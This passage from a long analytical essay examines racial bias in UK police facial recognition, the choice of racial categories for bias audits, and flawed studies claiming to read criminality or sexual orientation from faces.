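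The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The council's documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many of the lost leads were good. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 cut false positives from 32.6% to 0.2% and reduced correct matches by only 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that most of the lost leads were wrong. But blurred stills get lower scores, so a high threshold will reject more correct matches in real investigations than it did in the test. A fall in the number of leads doesn't show that the police lost a good deal of useful information, though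 they may have.

DESIblitz quotes the council's lead for the database as saying that police had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Police also reissued their training and guidance, and said they were confident these safeguards protected the public from the bias. Pete Fussey, who used to review the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias.

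The police have a reasonable argument if officers check every lead properly. An officer then spends some time ruling out a wrong name on the list, and nobody gets arrested. Without those checks, the lower threshold exposes more innocent people to investigation, and a disproportionate number of them are Black or Asian.

The public found out in December 2025, when the government published the test. The Home Office said that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold forces were using, but the Home Office did say that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, the rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, where the disparities were large.

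The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had not known about the bias either. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, and called this disappointing.

### The replacement algorithm

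The Home Office responded mainly by buying different software, from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it with the same volunteers and nearly the same database. The lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for photographs of two different people was 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the software missed no matches and made no false ones in any group. This is an improvement on Cognitec's software, which had no such threshold.

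Outside that range, the differences reappear. At a threshold of 2,010, the new software returned a stranger in 9.1% of searches for Black women and 3.2% of searches for White women. The laboratory did not find the differences by ethnicity and sex statistically significant, so a nearly threefold difference could count as equitable. Above the range, the software starts to miss people, and at 7,727 it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

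In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* described the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias". The test doesn't fully support that claim. Zero errors in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.08%, which could become 8% in a database a hundred times as large. The uncertainty is greater still because the searches involved only 401 people. Blurred images could also lower the scores for correct matches into the range of scores for strangers, and police would again have to choose between more leads and fewer false matches.

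In 2025, the Home Office planned to test the software operationally in early 2026. It now says forces can start using it in 2027.

### Two studies in Essex

Essex Police has used live facial recognition regularly since August 2024 and attributes more than 120 arrests to it. The force uses Corsight's Apollo 4 software. It commissioned one study from the University of Cambridge and another from the National Physical Laboratory, and describes both in *Live Facial Recognition*.

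Both studies found that the software was better at correctly identifying Black men on the watchlist than people in any other group. The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge study but not in the laboratory's. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results, and that the ICO made the pause public.

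The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The National Physical Laboratory had each volunteer walk past cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised Black men on 94% of their walks and White men on 86%. Differences this large among the six groups would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the laboratory could not rule out chance, but this does not show that the software treats the groups equally.

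Part of the gap may also come from location. The recognition rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on one day at Piccadilly Circus, and more Black volunteers came on that day than on any other.

#### Who is harmed when the system works better on one group?

A higher true positive rate for Black men doesn't put an innocent Black man at greater risk of a false match. One could argue that nobody has a right to go unrecognised because of a technical weakness in the software, and that the people harmed by the disparity are the victims of the White offenders it misses.

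Still, the police would be enforcing the same law more strictly against one group. If 100 wanted Black men and 100 wanted White men walked past the cameras, the software would flag about 94 of the Black men and 86 of the White men. Even if every stop were justified, the Black men would be more likely to be caught for the same offence. How much this matters depends on who is on the watchlist and why. If it includes missing people at risk of harm, being recognised is a benefit, and White people are less likely to receive it.

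The make-up of the watchlist can matter more than the recognition rate. If 200 Black men and 100 White men were on the watchlist and all of them walked past the camera, the software would flag 188 of the Black men and 86 of the White men. Essex Police says it doesn't normally collect demographic data on its watchlists, so it can't routinely check for this.

#### False alerts in Essex

Essex Police writes that neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people, and that this had been the main national concern. It omits the National Physical Laboratory's finding that the software was not equitable at a threshold of 50 with 18,000 people on the watchlist. In that test, the false alert rate varied significantly between groups and exceeded one per 1,000 passes for Black women. College of Policing guidance suggests staying below that rate. At the same threshold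 with only 1,800 people on the watchlist, the software passed the laboratory's equitability test.

The laboratory called the software equitable at 55, the threshold Essex Police has chosen, but there is little evidence for this. It used a watchlist of 180,000 to produce enough errors to measure, yet got only seven false alerts, from three people. The group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven. Scaled down to a watchlist of 18,000, the rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200, just inside the guidance. If two of the 60 Black women had each set off five false alerts, instead of one, the rate would have been about 1 in 600. At a threshold of 50, Black women set off 16 of the 21 false alerts.

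The force also consulted Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, who advised against going below 50 without an exceptional operational need. He saw no case for going above 55, because the software would then miss more offenders. Essex Police also says that it found no disparity between groups in its own records of what happened after an alert, and that Corsight has since reduced the differences in recognition.

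### Whom officers choose to scan

When police use facial recognition on a phone, officers choose whom to scan before the software does anything. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, gives figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from the force. In 2025, officers in South Wales scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned and about 7% of the local population, so officers were roughly four times as likely to scan a person from an ethnic minority as a White person.

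Population may be the wrong comparison, because officers don't meet a random sample of residents. Most of the scans involved people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. In the same area, 11% of the people police arrest are from ethnic minorities. Relative to arrests, people from minorities were still about two and a half times as likely as White people to be scanned. Arrests are an imperfect benchmark too, because officers choose whom to arrest. If those choices were biased, the comparison would hide some of the bias in the scans.

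The force said that the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach. A better algorithm would make a false match less likely in each scan but would not change whom officers choose to scan. Even if its error rates were equal across groups, it would still produce more false matches for the group that officers scan more. If officers scan one group at four times the rate of another, and the software is twice as likely to mismatch members of that group, a person in it has eight times the chance of a false match.

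### From a match to an arrest

A false match does not lead directly to an arrest. According to the Home Office, a trained operator first compares the faces that the database returns with the original image. If the operator sees a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence before acting. The Home Office treats the software's results as intelligence rather than evidence, and says these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person.

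The National Physical Laboratory did not test these checks, but the police inspectorate examined them in a report published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which also relies on the Guardian, quotes inspectors as saying that some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR) "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". The inspectors also found that some investigators didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match, and that in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action.

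Inspectors also warned that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had searched with blurred images or images containing several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so some people who should not have been in the database were at risk of a false match.

The defence of the 2024 reversal depended on officers checking the results, and these findings weaken it. But the inspectors did not find that checks usually fail. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, said he was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities".

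By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents Wilding and Boffey saw. That may be weak evidence that none happened if nobody was looking for them. Big Brother Watch says police don't log their use of the software, so a person might become a suspect without ever learning why.

Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, did learn why. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police arrested him at home in Southampton for a burglary in a city he had never visited, and held him for close to ten hours. The software had wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage, who Choudhury says looked ten years younger. He is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police. Live cameras have led to similar mistakes. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife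 crime in London, says that after a false alert, officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition by March 2026, and called such errors "as much human as machine". Most of the people arrested were not white, but they included a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate for any group, especially since nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests or how many wrongful arrests have gone unnoticed.

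The software's and the police's shares of the blame for a mistaken arrest don't have to add up to 100%, because a change to either could have been enough to prevent it. In Choudhury's case, a better algorithm might never have listed him, and an officer who noticed the difference in age or checked where he had been could have prevented the arrest anyway. The software ranked a stranger highly, which is hardly a malfunction if the search has no threshold. The police then accepted the resemblance as grounds for an arrest.

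Human reviewers also have a hard task. The software has picked out the most similar faces from millions, so an innocent person on the list will probably look a lot like the suspect. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as a phone record or an alibi, is therefore a better check than a second look at the photograph.

### Audits and the planned law

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported good practice and areas for improvement in how forces handle the data, after audits that included Leicestershire's retrospective searches. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO wanted forces to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

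The inspectorate complained that there was no comprehensive law on police facial recognition, which made it hard for forces to know what they were allowed to do. A week earlier, on 4 November 2026, the Home Office had announced plans for one. Under these plans, police could use live cameras only where they believed wanted people might be present, and forces would need to have their technology independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would oversee forces and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop one using the technology. The government also plans a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses such as shops.

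The Home Office argues for the technology mainly by citing results. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the announcement doesn't compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

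Compulsory testing would not have stopped police chiefs from lowering the threshold in 2024, because they already had an independent test that showed the disparity. The law would have to specify what follows from a bad result, who must be told, and who can overrule a force that prefers more leads. It would also have to define bias so that a system can't pass just because the test sample was small.

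William Webster, the government's independent commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but thought they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He expects the answers in the Police Reform Bill, which the government has not yet put before Parliament.

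## Which racial categories can an audit use without repeating race science?

Under the Home Office's plans, British police forces would have to get their facial recognition tested for racial bias. A tester first has to assign a race to each person in the test photographs. Morton also began by sorting his skulls into Blumenbach's five groups. But an auditor who refuses to sort people can't find out whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

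*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes the same dilemma for software in general. If developers ignore race, their systems will reproduce existing racial inequality, because so much other information about people is correlated with race. But using racial categories, even to make a system fairer, helps preserve a classification that began as a ranking.

### Seven ways to label a face

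| Label | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared ethnicity | The group a person says they belong to | How other people see them |
| Country of birth | Where a person was born | Minorities and the children of migrants |
| Annotator's label | How a stranger classifies the face in a photograph | How the person identifies |
| Classifier's label | Software's imitation of annotators | How the person identifies, and any face unlike those in its training data |
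| Fitzpatrick skin type | How easily skin burns and tans, in six types | Face shape, ancestry and many differences between darker shades |
| Monk skin tone | The closest of ten reference shades | Face shape and ancestry |
| Measured skin colour | The light that skin reflects | Face shape, ancestry and how other people see the person |

The right label depends on what the auditor wants to know. Self-declared ethnicity is usually best for a test with volunteers, since the auditor can ask them. It is less suitable for studying whom police officers choose to scan, because officers act on what they see. An officer may take a man who calls himself mixed-race to be Black, and an annotator's label could be closer to that impression than the man's own.

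Country of birth has the advantage that governments already record it. But a woman born in Warsaw to Nigerian parents would count as Eastern European. NIST reduces this problem by choosing countries with little recent migration, but its regional comparisons therefore leave out many of the world's most mixed populations.

A classifier can label a million photographs with little effort, but it is trained on annotators' labels and so reproduces their habits. Unlike a volunteer's answer on a form, it can also be used to find and label strangers in a crowd who never agreed to take part in a test. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) cites Chinese surveillance systems trained to pick out people who look like Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

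Skin-tone labels avoid racial categories, although auditors often use them as a substitute for race. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for white patients, and the types for brown and black skin came later. Researchers who grade photographs on this scale are guessing from the skin's appearance how it would react to the sun. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed his ten-shade scale to cover darker skin in more detail, and Google released it in 2022. Monk's scale describes appearance directly, but a person still has to pick the closest shade.

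An instrument held against the skin removes that judgement. One common measure, the individual typology angle, combines the skin's lightness *L* (from 0 to 100) with its yellowness *b*:

angle = arctan((*L* − 50) / *b*)

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 18 has an angle of about 40°, which counts as "intermediate". If a researcher calculates the angle from a photograph that is slightly too dark, the lightness might come out as 58. The angle is then 24°, and the same person counts as "tan". *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) reports that large models that handle both images and text also struggle to recognise skin tones accurately.

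### One test, two answers

Suppose an auditor runs 4,000 searches for people who are not in a database, 1,000 from each of four groups.

| Ancestry | Skin tone | Searches | False matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | Lighter | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| East Asian | Lighter | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| South Asian | Darker | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| West African | Darker | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |

An auditor who records only skin tone finds 20 false matches in 2,000 searches for lighter-skinned people and the same for darker-skinned people. Both rates are 1%, so the system appears to treat everyone alike. Recording ancestry reveals a false match rate nine times as high for East Asian people as for European people.

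Ancestry labels can also hide a disparity. Suppose a camera underexposes dark skin, and the software fails to recognise 9 of 900 lighter-skinned Brazilians and 10 of 100 darker-skinned ones. An auditor who has recorded only that all 1,000 people are Brazilian will see a miss rate of 1.9% and cannot tell that it is 1% for the lighter-skinned group and 10% for the darker-skinned group.

An auditor can reasonably choose labels according to the possible cause of the errors. Skin tone is relevant to camera exposure, while false matches between strangers seem to depend more on which groups' faces the network has learned to tell apart. Auditors rarely know the cause in advance, so it is safer to record both skin tone and racial category.

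### Same names, different groups

Two datasets with the same racial categories may assign people to them differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) examined four face datasets that researchers use to test fairness. All four have the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, or close equivalents. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset to learn how its annotators assigned race, then compared the classifiers' labels for the same faces.

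The classifier trained on a set called BFW gave the annotators' label to 90% of the BFW faces held back for testing, but to only 64% of the faces in another set, FairFace. Khan and Fu also collected photographs of eight ethnic groups and measured how consistently the four classifiers labelled each group. They used Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

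It is 1 when the classifiers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

| Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

These samples are small, and Khan and Fu picked the photographs by hand, so minor differences between groups mean little. But the gap between Gambians and Ethiopians, two African groups, is large. Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces and that the classifiers learned a stereotype from them. They saw a similar pattern among people labelled White, where the classifiers were most likely to agree about those who were blond.

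Another possible explanation is that each set lacks some kinds of face, so its classifier labels those faces unreliably. To check this, Khan and Fu split each set into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers from the same set usually agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different whole sets did, despite having much less training data. This suggests that the sets' annotators followed different rules. But agreement was only 3% to 9% higher on average, and some of that difference may arise because photographs in the same set have a similar style.

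The risk for an auditor is that a supplier removes a disparity for "Black" faces in one dataset but leaves it in place for Ethiopians. Documentation often doesn't help. Scheuerman and colleagues examined 92 face image databases and found that the vast majority cited no source for their race and gender categories and did not describe how they were applied.

### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM's gender classifier did badly in *Gender Shades* in 2018. The next year, in *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), IBM tried to describe the variety of human faces in more detail than race or skin colour allows, so that developers could check whether their training data covered the full range. The paper compared eight existing datasets and found that in six of them more than 80% of the faces were lighter-skinned, though the definition of "lighter" varied between datasets.

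The researchers took nearly a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and annotated them using ten coding schemes. Three covered craniofacial distances, areas and ratios, which describe the size and spacing of features such as the eyes, nose and forehead. Others covered symmetry, contrast, skin colour, age and gender. They preferred continuous scales to schemes that only sorted faces into categories. A developer could then notice that a training set had few faces with wide noses, and collect more, without assigning anyone a race.

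Critics thought this looked like craniometry. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2019) accused the makers of several datasets of using facial landmarks as "latter-day calipers". IBM's researchers had cited evidence that skin colour was a weak predictor of race, and Crawford and Paglen asked why that should lead anyone to look at skull shapes. In O'Brien's *The disturbing junk science of craniometry is enjoying a resurgence* (2019), Crawford said IBM was in some ways reviving the belief that biology is destiny. IBM did not answer O'Brien's questions.

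The comparison is only partly fair. IBM's researchers measured faces in photographs rather than skulls, did not rank anyone and drew no conclusions about intelligence or character. The more serious weakness in their approach is that varied measurements don't guarantee equal treatment. A training set could include every width of nose and still have too few Black women, and an auditor could not tell from the measurements alone whether a system trained on it made more mistakes with them.

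IBM also had not asked the people in the photographs for permission. Raicu's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* reports that some Flickr users were surprised and disconcerted when NBC News told them in March 2019 that IBM had annotated their pictures with details of facial geometry and skin tone. Harvey's *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021) lists "party", "family" and "wedding" among the ten most common tags in a sample of the photographs. Photographers could ask IBM to remove a picture, but they could not easily find out whether it was included, and removal did not affect copies that researchers already had. About 250 organisations had requested access. By January 2020, the apparent download link led to a general page about trust in AI.

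Illinois residents used a state biometric privacy law to sue IBM and several companies that had obtained the dataset. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement, while Microsoft and Amazon won theirs without a trial. Google also won at first but later settled, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

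### Sony's FHIBE

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, Sony's set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants provided their own labels and agreed to the use of their images for testing AI. They typically earned 12 times the local minimum wage, and they can withdraw at any time and keep the money. If someone withdraws, Sony publishes a new version without their photographs and tells users to delete the old one.

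FHIBE participants reported their own ancestry by continental region, such as Africa or Asia, and could add a subregion, such as Eastern Africa. They could choose more than one. They also gave their pronouns, which Sony's researchers considered less sensitive than gender identity. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, they chose from six colours to describe their natural skin tone and how it looked in each photograph. FHIBE pairs each colour with a Fitzpatrick type, wrongly equating skin shade with a tendency to burn.

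Xiang and colleagues found much larger disparities between groups defined by both ancestry and skin tone than between groups defined by either alone. This supports recording both, but part of the increase could be noise. Dividing FHIBE by age, pronoun, ancestry subregion and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer.

FHIBE's extra labels were more useful when two datasets disagreed. Software for detecting people in photographs did better with darker-skinned people in FHIBE but with lighter-skinned people in another dataset, FACET. The researchers found that one detector's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE photographs showing most of the body, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

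The people in FHIBE are not a representative sample of the world. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and older people are underrepresented. Participants had to pass an English test and could not live in mainland China or in four US states, including Illinois (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Consent was also expensive. Sony spent about $308,500 collecting images and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, not counting the work of 25 staff.

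A British police force could not use FHIBE to meet the planned testing requirement, because the dataset's terms forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement. They also forbid testing physiognomic software and trying to infer participants' race from their photographs. These terms respect what participants agreed to, but auditors of some of the riskiest systems must find other data.

### Do labels make race look natural?

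Asking people to label themselves avoids relying on a stranger's guess, but somebody still has to write the list of options. Benthall and Haynes argue that in the United States, law and politics have largely decided those options. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". A year later the Court kept the category of white people but changed the test for belonging to it, refusing Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, on the ground that he was Caucasian but not white.

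When a dataset lists race beside each photograph, it hides the history of its racial categories and makes race look like a property of the face. A developer can then train a classifier on the labels and report that it recognises race with 90% accuracy. That figure only measures how often the software matches the labels people assigned, though it can be mistaken for a discovery about human biology. *Auto-essentialization* (Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, 2021) uses its title term for automated systems that revive colonial ideas of essential differences between people, and applies it particularly to gender.

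*Facing Identity* (2024) describes Giggle, a social network for women that used a gender classifier to check applicants' faces before letting them in. The company treated the classifier's guess as objective and gave it more weight than a user's own account of her gender.

Benthall and Haynes propose to avoid racial labels by detecting segregation directly. A program would analyse where people live and whom they know, find segregated groups, and use those groups to make outcomes fairer. Hanna and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that it would be "a grave error" to replace existing racial categories with inferred ones. In Khan and Fu's summary of their view, the race that others believe people to be affects them, so the analysis has to include that belief. The proposal would also be hard to apply to passport photographs, which contain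 no information about neighbours or friends.

The best reply to the critics is that some harms can't be detected without labels. The National Physical Laboratory had to record its volunteers' ethnicity and sex to find that the police's old software returned wrong faces more often for Black women than for other groups.

Another example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It did not take race as an input, but journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They used the race that the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had recorded for each defendant. Benthall and Haynes complain that the ensuing debate largely ignored how the office had decided who was Black. That is a good reason to investigate the labels, but the journalists could not have made the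 comparison without them.

Removing a racial category doesn't necessarily stop discrimination. Facebook once let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from their activity on the site. It withdrew the option after ProPublica showed that advertisers could use the option to keep Black, Hispanic and Asian people from seeing housing ads. Researchers later found that advertisers could still discriminate in other ways.

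### Measuring treatment and explaining people

An auditor can compare a system's errors by race without treating race as an inborn quality, just as a hospital can compare ambulance response times by postcode. If patients in one postcode wait twice as long, the hospital has found a problem, even though the boundaries are arbitrary. Similarly, "The software wrongly matched Black women more often than White women" describes what the software did to people whom society puts in those groups.

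Morton used race to explain what people were, so it mattered whether his groups were real biological units. An audit needs only categories that people apply to themselves or one another, and a clear record of how the testers applied them.

An auditor can use racial categories to find where a system makes more errors, but still has to find out why. An auditor who finds more false matches among East Asians, for example, might wrongly conclude that East Asians look more alike, even though some algorithms tell them apart well. Xiang and colleagues looked for the cause when three face-matching models they tested were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her". They traced the difference to hairstyles, which varied more in that group, and suggested making the models more robust to changes in hairstyle.

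## Can a machine read character from a face?

Researchers have trained neural networks to predict criminality, sexual orientation, politics and personality from photographs, and they usually report results above chance. Critics reply that the networks rely on *shortcuts*, incidental features such as a smile or a camera angle that let a model predict a label without detecting the claimed quality. Hairstyle can also help a model predict a trait if people with that trait tend to wear their hair a certain way, whereas a change of hairstyle can confuse face-matching software.

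In one carefully controlled study of political views, a weak signal remained after the researchers removed the obvious shortcuts, but it is much too weak to judge an individual by. There is no good evidence of any signal for criminality.

### What the labels record

A network learns from labelled photographs, so it can only learn to predict the labels. A label may record what somebody did, such as stealing a car. It may instead record what an institution wrote about them, such as a conviction for theft, or how strangers judge their face. Many thieves have no convictions, and strangers may distrust an honest man's face.

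Confusion between behaviour and impressions led to a dispute over a 2020 paper by Safra, Chevallier, Grèzes and Baumard. They trained an algorithm to imitate people's ratings of how trustworthy a face looks, then applied it to European portraits from 1500 to 2000. The scores rose over the centuries, and they called this rise "suggestive of an actual shift in social trust".

Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy*, objected that looking trustworthy is different from behaving that way. People sometimes smile in discomfort, and liars try to look honest. Safra and colleagues later added a note to their online data explaining that their algorithm rates only perceived trustworthiness.

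The algorithm was a poor guide even to that, since its scores for real faces had a correlation of only 0.22 with people's ratings. It was trained on computer-generated white faces and the opinions of mostly Western participants, who may not see a face as a sixteenth-century viewer would have. The scores could also have risen because sitters and painters came to prefer softer expressions, rather than because trust increased.

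Spanton and Guest think the algorithm is physiognomy even if it only predicts impressions, because it systematizes a human bias. That seems too strong. A researcher can predict that strangers will distrust a man's face without believing they are right, perhaps to study their prejudice. The prediction becomes physiognomy when somebody treats the score as evidence about the man.

### Police files and company websites

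The best-known attempt to detect criminals from their faces used official records as labels. Wu and Zhang, who defended their study in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), collected ID-style photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars, and labelled 730 of them criminals and 1,126 non-criminals. They cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 pixels on a side, removed the colour and evened out the brightness. Their best network classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly, compared with 60.7% for calling every man a non-criminal.

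Some of the "criminals" may not have committed a crime. Police had published 330 of the 730 photographs as wanted suspects, who may not have been convicted. Wu and Zhang later admitted that treating court convictions as the truth had been "a serious oversight". They also said they had only wanted to find out whether a machine could learn people's first impressions of strangers. Their labels don't fit that aim, because they came from the police rather than from people's impressions.

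A bigger problem is that the two groups' photographs came from different sources. The criminals' pictures were government ID portraits. Most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, which presumably want their staff to look approachable. The classifier could therefore have separated the groups by differences between the sources that had nothing to do with criminality.

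In his Scientific American essay *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images*, the psychologist Alexander Todorov points out that in the sample pictures the criminals wore T-shirts and the non-criminals wore suits. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped out the clothes. But cropping doesn't remove a facial expression. They had reported that the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was on average 19.6% smaller in criminals, and smiling increases that angle because it widens the mouth.

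Wu and Zhang say they controlled for obvious expressions, such as smiling, but not fainter ones. Some Western readers saw a hint of a smile in the averaged non-criminal faces. Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues did not, although they found those faces somewhat more relaxed. A network could probably use a difference that people can notice in averaged faces.

Two of their checks don't rule out the possibility that the network relied on a shortcut. When they gave the photographs random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had not just memorised the pictures. But random labels also break the link between the label and the source of the photograph, so this check can't detect a shortcut. They also added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%. The network could still have been using expression, because a smile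 remains visible through a little noise.

Wu and Zhang had no data on the men's social class and expected that controlling for it would lower the accuracy. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees. Charles Goring had avoided part of this problem a century earlier by comparing convicts with one another. Wu and Zhang knew which offenders had committed violent crimes, so they could have compared those men with the other offenders.

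Other researchers have made the same mistake. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* describes a paper from George Mason University whose photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different settings. The paper was retracted for lack of ethics approval rather than for this flaw.

### Sexual orientation and dating photographs

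In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published a study that used pictures from an American dating website to predict sexual orientation. According to KQED, the study used 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, with gay and straight men and women in equal numbers. All were white, and the labels came from what people said about themselves. Wang and Kosinski used existing face-recognition software to turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, then trained a simple statistical model to predict the label from it.

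They measured accuracy by giving the model photographs of one gay and one straight person and checking whether it gave the gay person the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time. With one photograph of each person, the model was right for 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women. With five photographs of each, it was right for 91% and 83%. Human judges were right for 61% and 54%.

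Wang and Kosinski noticed that the faces of people the model rated most likely to be gay were slightly less typical of the person's sex. This fits a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang say that the fit does not prove the theory and that the study was not about the origins of sexual orientation.

#### Glasses, beards and camera angles

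*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018) summarises a simpler explanation proposed by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Todorov. They looked at Wang and Kosinski's composite faces and saw differences that had little to do with bone structure. Of the two female composites, only the straight one wore eyeshadow. Both gay composites had traces of glasses. The straight male composite had more facial hair and a darker face than the gay one.

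They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and sexual orientation. Straight women were more likely to wear make-up, and gay men and women were more likely to say they liked how they looked in glasses. Straight men were more likely to work outdoors, which could explain the darker face. Answers to eight of the questions distinguished gay from straight women with 70% accuracy, almost as good as the network's 71% from one photograph.

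Wang and Kosinski had also built a model that used only the outlines and positions of facial features, which make-up should not affect much. The three critics suggested that this model might be detecting the camera angle. A photograph from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. If straight men tend to hold the phone lower than gay men, their jaws could look larger in the photos even if there is no real difference.

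Todorov's essay gives other evidence that the choice of photograph matters. In one early study, people guessed men's sexual orientation correctly about 58% of the time from dating pictures, but only 52% from pictures the men's friends had posted. In another, people guessed correctly whether someone was rich or poor 57% of the time from dating pictures and 51.5% from standardised ones.

#### Leuner's blurred faces

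Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 photographs from dating websites and added a model that had no information about the shape of the face, because each image was blurred to just 25 coloured squares.

| Model | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, whole face | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial features | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred image | 63% | 72% |

Predictions from the blurred images were as accurate as predictions from the positions of the facial features. Nobody can see a jaw or a nose in 25 squares, so the model must have used colour and brightness, which depend on lighting, make-up, suntan and background. This shows that a model can do nearly as well as the full network without using facial shape, though the full network may still have used it.

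Leuner's data may have contained another shortcut. More than 90% of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two websites for gay users, while all those of straight people came from a third, general website. Leuner did not restrict the photographs by race or country. If the websites differed in where their users lived or how they processed pictures, a model could have learned to recognise the website.

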